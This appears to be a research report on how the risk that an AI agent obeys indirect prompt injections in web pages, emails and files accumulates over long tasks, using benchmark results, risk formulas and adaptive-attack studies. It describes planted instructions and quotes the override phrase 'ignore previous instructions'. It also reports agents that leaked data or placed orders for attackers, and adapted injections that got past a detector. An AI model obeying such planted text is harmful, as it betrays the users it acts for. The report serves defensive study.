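# How Exposure to Manipulation Grows with the Length of an AI Agent's Task

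## What a long agent task is and how outside text can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a web search or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again until the job is finished. Along the way it reads a lot of text that its user did not write and has never seen, and some of the people who wrote it may want the agent to do something else. The question is whether longer tasks make agents easier to manipulate and, if so, how.

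In the example used throughout this report, a manager asks an agent to compare suppliers of cardboard boxes, check the quotes that have come in by email, and order 2,000 boxes from the cheapest supplier that can deliver within two weeks. The agent reads forty web pages and several emails before it places the order. On one of those pages, the seller has added a line in white letters on a white background saying that purchasing assistants should treat this seller as already approved and order from it. The manager would see nothing odd on the page, but the agent reads the page's underlying text, so it gets the line along with the price list.

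### The loop and the context

A language model only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call a scaffold, connects the model to its tools and keeps the loop going. In the supplier task the loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold puts together the opening text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the manager's request.
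2. The model reads this text and writes an action, say a search for box manufacturers.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text.
4. The model reads the whole text again, request and results together, and writes its next action, which is to open the first result.
5. The scaffold adds the contents of that page below the search results, and the cycle repeats until the model has placed the order and writes a final answer.

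An episode is one such run, from request to final answer. The model's context is all the instructions, history and tool results it can see when it chooses its next action. By the time the agent is ready to order, its context may hold three sentences from the manager and forty pages from strangers. In a very long episode, the scaffold may replace older parts of the context with a summary, which is called compaction, but the summary draws on the same mixture of sources.

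This mixture matters because the model has no separate channel for instructions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), explained the problem at a conference covered in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and no reliable mechanism enforces a boundary of privilege between the system prompt, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves. Ordinary software does have such boundaries, so a spreadsheet adding up a column of prices will not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. A scaffold can label a web page as outside material, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and their effect depends on the model having learned to heed them.

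### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. (In a direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text.) The attacker only has to put text where the agent is likely to look, and needs no access to the agent, the scaffold or the user's account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a case similar to the supplier task, in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently an inquiry from a vendor, contains white text that tells the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it writes the drafts. The user sees the drafts arrive and has no reason to suspect anything.

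An injection tries to replace or extend the manager's request, whereas a seller who lies about prices only gives the agent bad information. The lie may lead the agent to order from the wrong firm, but the agent is still trying to carry out the request. The two can overlap, as in a false note that the manager has "already approved" a seller, which is partly a lie and partly an order. Some attacks that unfold over many steps exploit this overlap.

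Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentDyn*, a set of tests for agent security, why an agent cannot in practice protect itself by ignoring every instruction in outside text. Most instructions on the web are harmless, and many are necessary. For example, "Please log in first" on a checkout page is a third-party instruction, and an agent that ignores it cannot buy anything. Where an instruction appears also matters, since a sentence in a site's official controls is generally more reliable than the same sentence in a customer review. In the supplier task, a page may state that buyers must enter a trade code to see wholesale prices, and the agent should probably do so. That sentence has the same grammar as the hidden line, so to tell them apart the agent has to judge, on page after page, who wrote the text and whether following it serves the manager's request.

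What an attacker gains depends on what the agent can do. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The purchasing agent has all three, since it can read the firm's inbox, browse strangers' pages and send emails. A successful injection could therefore make it not only choose the wrong boxes but also email the rival quotes to the seller who wrote the hidden line. Poireault reported Fogel's more general point that an injection used to produce a bad answer, but can set off a chain of real actions when the model has tools.

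### Three ways to measure length

The length of an episode is its task horizon, which people measure in steps, in tokens or in the time a skilled person would need. The supplier task takes about fifty steps: forty pages to open, the emails, a few searches and the order. Its length in tokens depends on how wordy the pages are, but at 2,000 tokens a page, the forty pages alone would add 80,000 tokens to the context. A skilled person would need perhaps half a day for the whole task.

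Security tests usually measure task length in steps, and their tasks are short. Li and colleagues count an average of one step per task in two widely used benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, and 3.49 in a third, AgentDojo. Tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, average 7.10 steps, and its shopping tasks, which are closest to the supplier example, average 9.30. The supplier task is about five times as long as those shopping tasks, so a good part of what we can say about long episodes is extrapolated from shorter ones.

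Human working time is the unit behind the best-known estimates of what agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, in which the probability of success falls as the logarithm of human time t rises:

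P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the fitted curve crosses one half, where log t = a/b. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions.

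Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The article describes METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. In May, METR had called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short to test the strongest models. The November task suite adds much longer ones.

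It is easy to read too much into the one-week figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time add unequal difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, while everyday work is messier. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that take people two to four hours.

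The kind of task matters even more for an agent that browses. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use, where the model works from images of the screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived screens poorly. If that ratio still held, a forty-hour week of software work would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of clicking through websites. The gap may well have narrowed since, and an agent that receives pages as plain text avoids much of the perception problem.

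The time a task would take a human also doesn't determine how much outside text an agent reads. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel, and it treats a search through an enormous pile of text the same way. What it counts as a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. By that standard, much of the supplier task is a short job done forty times, yet it brings forty strangers' pages into one context. An agent debugging a firm's own code might do what would be a week of human work and read almost nothing from outside. A rising time horizon therefore shows that people can hand over bigger jobs, but how much hostile text an agent meets depends on what the work leads it to read.

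### Exposure, susceptibility and what lasts

Researchers score attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A trial typically pairs one user task with one injection. AgentDyn, for instance, has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks, and it pairs those that share a setting to get 560 cases.

ASR mixes two things together: whether the agent read the injected text at all, and whether it obeyed. Conditional ASR separates them by counting only the trials in which the agent did read it. In symbols,

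ASR = P(agent reads the injection) × P(attack succeeds | agent has read it)

and the second factor is the conditional ASR. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers run the supplier task 100 times with the hidden line on one of the forty pages. In 60 runs the agent settles on a supplier before it opens that page. In the other 40 it reads the line, and in 10 of those it orders from the attacker. The ASR is 10% and the conditional ASR is 25%. Then the testers run a short version in which the agent always opens the attacker's page, and it obeys in 15 runs out of 100, so both rates are 15%. Going by ASR alone, the long task looks safer. But an agent that had read the line was more likely to obey it in the long task than in the short one.

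In this report, exposure is how often an agent reads injected text during an episode, and susceptibility is the probability that it obeys an injection it has read. Conditional ASR estimates susceptibility. The estimate can be too low because an agent may try to obey and fail, so Li and colleagues keep their injected instructions simple enough for agents to carry out. The estimate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic computes its rate over the attacks that each model encountered, which comes close to a conditional ASR, but the attacker in its test adapts and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Its rate is therefore not comparable to one from a single fixed injection, even with the same denominator.

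The risk over a whole episode depends on exposure, on susceptibility at each reading, and on how long the planted content keeps influencing the agent. Exposure should rise almost automatically with task length wherever the extra steps bring in more outside text, and the formula for cumulative risk shows how fast small chances add up. Susceptibility might rise as the context fills and forty pages of other text follow the manager's three sentences. It might also stay flat, or even fall if the agent has by then settled on a plan that a stray instruction does not fit. Only experiments that hold exposure constant can decide between these possibilities.

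Duration gets less attention than the other two. A line that the agent reads at step 12 is normally still in its context at step 50, so the model processes it again each time it chooses an action. An attacker can therefore write an instruction that takes effect only at checkout, thirty-odd steps later. If the agent saves a note to long-term memory that this seller is the firm's preferred supplier, the attack can continue after the task ends and affect next month's order.

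An agent can also go wrong on a long task without an attacker. It may make an error, such as misreading a price per hundred boxes as a price per box on the ninth page, and then rank the other suppliers against the wrong figure. Or it may drift, which means gradually departing from the goal it was given. For example, it may stop considering the two-week delivery limit around the thirtieth page and from then on look only for the lowest price. Either failure might make an attacker's work easier, since an agent that has lost track of the manager's conditions has less to check a suspicious instruction against. These failures also make the effect of manipulation harder to measure. If the firm ends up with boxes from the wrong supplier, nobody can tell from the order alone whether the hidden line, the misread price or the forgotten deadline was responsible. A test of manipulation on long tasks therefore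 needs matching runs in which nobody has planted anything.

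## How the risk adds up over many readings of untrusted text

An agent that ignores nearly every injection may still obey one eventually if it reads enough of them. How soon depends on q, the share of the items it reads (web pages, emails, files) that carry an injection, and s, its susceptibility to those injections.

### The baseline formula

A single reading leads to manipulation only if the item carries an injection and the agent obeys it. The probability of both is qs, so the agent gets through one reading safely with probability 1 − qs. If the readings are independent of each other, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − qs)^n, and

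risk over n readings = 1 − (1 − qs)^n

Suppose an agent reads 500 items for a research task, and 1 in 1,000 items carries an injection. The agent then has a 39% chance of reading at least one injection. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a single attack attempt succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At that rate, the risk that an injection succeeds at some point during the task is about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.2% on a newer set of attacks, which lowers the risk to 0.1%.

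While the risk is small, it is approximately nqs, so doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the risk, and halving the agent's susceptibility offsets that increase. The curve flattens only once the risk is large. At s = 4.7% and the same q, the risk would be about 0.2% over the forty pages of the supplier task and would reach 50% after about 14,700 readings.

This assumes that every item is equally likely to carry an injection, that s stays the same across readings, and that no two injections work together. Later sections discuss the last two assumptions.

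### How much text carries an injection

For the open web, 1 in 1,000 is far too high. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and validated the matches largely by hand. They found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. This is a lower bound because the search misses unusual wording, most languages other than English, and pages that show the injection only to AI agents. Still, the true share would have to be more than 100 times higher to reach 1 in 1,000.

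Many of these injections would also do little to a purchasing agent. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. More than half of the injections that site operators themselves placed are in HTTP headers, data that a server sends along with a page, so an agent that receives only the page's text never reads them.

Google scanned several monthly snapshots of the same archive, using a phrase search, then classification by its Gemini model, then human review. It found mostly pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute share. If injections in general grew at that pace, going from 8 per million to 1 in 1,000 would take more than four years.

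The numbers are similar on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can file a bug report that a project's AI agent may read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI agents, or 16 per million. Most were notes from projects to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about 1 in 3.3 million items.

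But agents don't read a random sample of the web or GitHub, and attackers choose their targets. In the GitHub data, 44% of the attacks targeted projects run by six large companies. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites overall, but even among those sites, rates were higher for job listings and shopping. Résumés may be the worst case so far, since candidates have a lot to gain and can guess that software will screen them first. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés.

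The table gives the risk over 500 readings for these different shares.

| Share of items with an injection | s = 0.2% | s = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per million (open web, measured) | 0.0008% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 100 (résumés, measured) | 1.0% | 21% |

At the same susceptibility, an agent screening 500 résumés faces more than a thousand times the risk of an agent reading 500 random web pages. This difference is much larger than the difference between the two columns, so the risk can depend more on what an agent reads than on which model it runs on.

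The right value of s also depends on who wrote the injections. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of their injections to 13 models asked to summarize the page. The models followed 3.9% of them when the page came as plain text and 1.1% when it came with its HTML code, which contains clues that a passage is hidden. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 8 of them at least in part, and the other four carried out none. Skilled attackers do better. In a browser test with attacks by professional testers, Anthropic found that 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, far above the 0.2% on the other benchmark. No attempts succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on.

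If an attacker knows that an agent will open a certain page, q drops out of the calculation. For example, a seller of cardboard boxes can expect buyers' agents to visit its price list, and once an agent does, the risk from that page is s.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

The formula's exponent assumes that the risks are independent. The published figures that come closest to testing this assumption are for attackers who make several attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to get an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking private data or making a payment. Anthropic took 1,130 attacks from it that had worked well across several models, and estimated how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. If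 every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares this probability with the reported rates and includes older results for Opus 4.5 from an earlier benchmark.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Reported success | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
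| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The reported rate is below the prediction in every row. Rounding does not explain the gap. Even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the predicted rate under independence would still be 2.2%. VentureBeat reported that in an older test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth.

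Among other developers' models, Muse Spark had the best result, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though it tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

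### Why repeated attempts succeed less often than independence predicts

Some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time. But ten attempts almost always break the one weak scenario and never break the rest, so the actual rate is about 10% and stays there however many more attempts the attacker makes.

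Real results can be nearly this lopsided. In a test of computer use, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a formula. They studied jailbreaks, in which the person typing to the model tries to get a harmful answer out of it, but the mathematics carries over to injections. Each scenario has its own success probability θ, which stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Across scenarios, θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with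 two parameters, α and β. The average single-attempt rate is α/(α + β), and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. After j failures, the next attempt therefore succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j), which shrinks as j grows. It shrinks because a scenario that has survived many attempts is probably one of the hard ones, not because the attempts get worse. For large k, the chance that all k attempts fail follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−α) rather than exponentially, as it would if the attempts were independent.

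A beta curve with α ≈ 0.15 and β ≈ 4.6 fits the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this curve, the first attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time, but an attacker who has failed 15 times has only a 0.7% chance on the sixteenth. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 38%, compared with 96% if attempts were independent. This fit doesn't test the model, because it uses two data points to set two parameters. Opus 4.5 has a third data point, which allows a test. A beta curve fitted to its rates at 1 and 10 attempts gives about 85% at 100 attempts. That is much higher than the reported 63%, though closer than the 99% expected under independence. One plausible reason is that some scenarios are practically impossible to break, and a beta curve cannot assign a success rate of exactly zero to a whole group of scenarios.

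The formula has done better on jailbreaks. From 100 attempts per harmful request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method can start out behind another and overtake it by the fifteenth attempt, so a single-attempt rate may not rank attacks correctly. They warn that α and β are specific to one set of requests, attacker and model, so the values shouldn't be carried over to another test.

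### When the attacker learns from failure

In the beta model, an attacker's twentieth attempt on a given scenario is no more likely to succeed than the first. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who improve after each failure. They ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks drawn from a collection of web pages, most of which carry injections that had appeared on real sites. The first attempt used the injection as found. If it failed, the test system restored the pages, tools and files to their starting state, one model used the agent's behavior to work out why, and another rewrote the injection. The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

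The column for independence shows what 64 attempts would achieve if each had the same chance as the first.

| Agent | Original injection | Independence at 64 attempts | Up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
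| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

Against six of the seven agents, all but Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded more often than independence predicts, in some cases several times as often. The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction, because differences in difficulty lower the success rate relative to the prediction while learning raises it. The ranking of agents also changes, with Kimi K2 among the best against the original injections but the worst against adapted ones.

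Some attacks only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to make it take an action, such as sending a message, submitting a form or placing an unwanted order for boxes. Attacks that required an action were harder. They succeeded in 7.90% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5, but still in 59% to 91% against the other five models.

Chen and colleagues then added a detector to one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector is a small model that checks each page before the agent reads it and replaces suspicious pages with a notice. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but the success rate of those injections fell by only about two thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%. Blocking a page can itself help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the task, which may explain part of the difference. A detector therefore doesn't necessarily reduce s in proportion to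 its catch rate.

The detector lowered the success rate of adapted attacks, but the benefit shrank as attempts increased. After eight attempts, the success rate was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. After 64 attempts, the rates were 84.18% and 93.55%. Nearly all the successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that the detector had let through.

False alarms also add up over a long task. The detector wrongly flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's success on its legitimate tasks dropped from 97.85% to 91.21%. At that false-alarm rate, an agent that reads forty clean pages would lose almost three on average and have only about a 6% chance of finishing without a false alarm. In the supplier task, one of the lost pages might be the cheapest seller's.

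### From an attacker's retries to an agent's readings

The figure "2.0% within 15 attempts" measures repeated attacks on the same scenario, not the risk to an agent that meets 15 injections during one task. In these tests, each attempt starts from a clean state, and an adaptive attacker sees how the agent reacted. An agent working through forty suppliers' pages reads text by different authors, few of whom have ever seen it fail, and it carries everything it has read from one page to the next. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually lack the test attacker's advantages, because they don't know how the target is set up and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

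The single-attempt rate carries over as an estimate of s for attacks of similar quality, but the slower growth over repeated attempts may not. That growth is slower because every attempt uses the same scenario, with the same θ. If each injection an agent reads is instead drawn independently, so that one may be crude and the next clever, only the average susceptibility matters, and the baseline formula holds however much the injections differ.

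What could slow the growth within an episode is something that all the readings share, such as a user request that leaves the agent no way to do what attackers want. In the most extreme case, the agent would obey every injection it reads in 4.7% of episodes and none in the others. Its average susceptibility would still be 4.7%, but the risk would be s multiplied by the chance of reading at least one injection:

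s × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

For 500 readings at 1 in 1,000, this gives 1.9% instead of 2.3%. The difference is small because the agent seldom reads more than one injection, so it hardly matters whether a second one would also have worked. The difference is much larger for résumés, because an agent that screens 500 of them reads about five injections. Its risk is between 4.7% and 21%, depending on how similar the five are. Injections on the web may be very similar. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they collected, and an agent that has ignored one copy of a template will probably ignore the next.

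These limits hold only if reading one injection does not change how the agent reacts to the next. If the agent becomes more susceptible during a task, or if several planted texts support each other, the true risk can be higher than the baseline formula gives.

Many agents reading the same page is a closer parallel to the attacker's retries. If 10,000 purchasing agents open the page with the hidden line and each obeys with probability 0.2%, about 20 orders go to the attacker on average, even though each manager faces a risk of only 1 in 500. The actual number could be far from 20, because agents that run on the same model and do similar tasks tend to resist or fail together.

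## Whether an injection works better early or late in a task

The formula for cumulative risk assumes that an agent is equally likely to obey an injection wherever it encounters one. Researchers have tested this by planting the same injection at different points in a task, or in tasks of different lengths. So far, whether the agent reads the injection first or fourth seems to matter little, but an agent appears less likely to obey a given injection in a long task than in a short one. The long task can still carry more total risk because the agent may encounter more injections.

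### When the task ends before the agent reaches the injection

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarizing a financial report. Each task had a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi ran every task five times with an injection, placing it in the output of the first tool call, then the second, and so on up to a fifth. An attack succeeded if the attacker's email address, link or other target appeared in an action the agent took, such as sending an email. The success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 0% at the fourth.

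But many of these agents never saw the injection. In one task, the user asks what meetings are coming up this week. When the injection was in the calendar, the agent read it and emailed the calendar data to the attacker. When the injection was in the contact list, the second tool in the sequence, the agent answered from the calendar and stopped before reading it. We can separate the two effects using Rashidi's counts.

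| Call with the injection | Runs | Agent read it | Agent obeyed | ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell at later calls mostly because many runs ended before the agent reached the injection. Even if the agent had obeyed 67% of the injections it read at every position, the ASR would have dropped to 23% at the second call and 13% at the fourth.

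The conditional ASR also falls, but this is based on very few readings. If position made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 would occur about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Pooling all 19 readings after the first call gives 6 successes, and the difference from the first call is then borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05).

The later readings also come from a different set of runs, because an agent makes a third call only if the task needs one, and a fourth or fifth call is outside the planned sequence. Rashidi inferred from the number of calls whether the agent had read the injection, and one of the two successes at the third position came from an agent that had called the third tool before its turn. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that an agent resists an injection better once it is well into a task.

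Rashidi repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, which never obeyed the injection. When the injection came at the first call, the model answered without using any tool in 9 of 20 runs, and in the other 11 it used a tool but ignored the injection. Because it never obeyed at the first call, this test cannot show whether later calls are safer.

Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns the agent could take, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. One figure gives attack success rates of 10%, 65% and 65% for limits of three, five and seven turns, with a note that the lowest limit blocks attacks. The abstract says the limit made no difference, and the detailed counts support this, with 12, 12 and 13 successes in 20 runs each (60%, 60% and 65%). The figure is almost certainly wrong, since its value for five turns also disagrees with the main experiment. Raising the limit doesn't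 make these tasks longer anyway, because the agent needs at most three calls.

Unread injections distort other tests as well. In *MobileProbe* (2026), a security test for agents that operate phones, 11% to 16% of runs missed the injection when testers placed it at points chosen for a different agent. The share fell to 4% to 6% when they chose the points from each agent's own path through the task.

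### Changing only the order of reading

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only when the agent reads the injection. Guo, Liu and colleagues did this in *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), using a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 must read from four workplace applications: GitHub, the chat program Slack, the wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira. They wrote 24 versions of the request, one for each possible order, and planted an injection in one application at a time. With five attacker goals and three positions within the text, this came to 1,440 runs. They counted only the runs in which the injection appeared word for word in what the agent retrieved.

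The agent obeyed 6.8% of the injections that it read first, 3.5% of those it read second, 5.4% of those it read third and 4.9% of those it read fourth. There is no steady trend, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But the rates are so low that the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The interval runs from 4.4% to 10.4% for the first position and from 1.9% to 6.2% for the second, so an injection that the agent reads first could be twice as likely to succeed as one it reads second. The test also covered only four positions, so it provides little evidence about an injection on the fortieth page of the supplier task.

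In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with longer tasks. They built a benchmark whose tasks average 15.56 steps, about twice as many as AgentDyn's, and planted injections at the earliest point where the agent would read them, at the second earliest, or at a random point. The earlier injections succeeded more often. However, the success rate covers all injections, including any the agent never read. The researchers chose points that the agent had reached in a run without an attack, but it may have taken a different path in later runs and missed some of the later injections.

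An early injection also gives the agent more time to act on it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks. When the agent obeyed an injection, it did so in the same step as it read it in only 29% of the banking runs and 66% of the chat runs, and did something else first in the rest. In the supplier task, an agent that reads an injection on the fifth page has thirty-five more pages and the checkout in which to obey it, while one that reads it on the fortieth page has only the checkout. An early injection could therefore succeed more often even if the agent found early and late text equally convincing.

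*VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that work from images of the screen, compared malicious messages in the agent's first screenshot with ones it saw later, for example in the last email of an inbox. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late messages, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was more vulnerable to the early ones. If timing itself has an effect, the direction may differ between models.

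### Where the injection stands

The source of an injection had a clearer effect than the order of reading. In the 1,440 runs, GPT-5.4 followed 6.9% of the injections it read in Slack and 1.4% of those it read in Jira. Guo and colleagues found much larger differences in programming tasks, where they planted the same text in four kinds of file. The table shows the conditional ASR for three of the seven attacker goals and the average across all of them.

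| Location of the injection | List all files for the attacker | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Average of seven goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README (project introduction) | 86% | 79% | 17% | 26% |
| To-do list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 18% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 10% |

An instruction looks ordinary in a README or to-do list, where a project normally explains what to do, but out of place in a data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, though they measured only behavior and cannot say whether the model represents anything like trust. The attacker's goal matters just as much. The agent often agreed to list files but never to delete the account file, wherever the instruction appeared.

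The comparison between web pages and emails is more relevant to the supplier task. GPT-4o, an older model, followed 55% to 64% of the injections in web pages and customer reviews, depending on the group of attacks, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. An injection's location within a page can also matter. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful injections against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on one networking site were in the "About" section of a profile.

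Within a single text, injections often work best at the end. GPT-4o followed 39.5% of the injections at the start of a text, 40.1% of those in the middle and 51.2% of those at the end. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding rates in workplace tasks were 2.3%, 3.3% and 5.7%, but position made almost no difference in programming tasks. Mou and colleagues also found that injections worked better in the later fields of a tool's output.

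One explanation is that models give extra weight to whatever they read last. Jia and colleagues tested something close to this by rearranging the context. The newest tool result normally comes almost at the end, but they moved the tool descriptions after it, so the injection ended only about a quarter of the way through the context. The injection's success rate fell from 48% to 29% in banking tasks and from 68% to 54% in chat tasks.

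This may also be why reading order had so little effect. New pages go at the end of the context, so an injection is near the end when the agent first reads it, whether at step 3 or step 40. But the most effective position varies by model. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' long-term memory, Kimi K2.6 was most vulnerable to text near the beginning or middle of a document, and position made only a modest difference for GPT-5.5.

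The choice of model matters more than any of this. Guo and colleagues measured these conditional attack success rates for the same injection wording in five agents.

| Agent's model | Programming tasks | Workplace tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Models also differ in which files they read. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its programming runs, so its high rate comes mostly from code and data files. An attacker who placed injections only in the README would rarely reach this model.

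The near-zero rates are for one standard wording, which developers may well have used in training. Li and colleagues suspect this of the newer models in AgentDyn, where the standard wording succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o but 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections, and its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 test cases where the standard wordings failed every time. Newer models can also resist one kind of attack but not another. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom engaged with pop-ups and similar distractions, but "direct prompt injection" succeeded about a third of the time against both.

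### Short tasks and long tasks

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of task length, rather than the injection's position within a task, by joining small programming jobs together. Short tasks had one job, medium tasks had two or three, and long tasks had four or five. All three groups used the same seven attacker goals, and again only injections that the agent had read counted.

| Task length | Tasks | Conditional ASR | 95% interval |
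|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 12 | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| Two or three jobs | 10 | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| Four or five jobs | 10 | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

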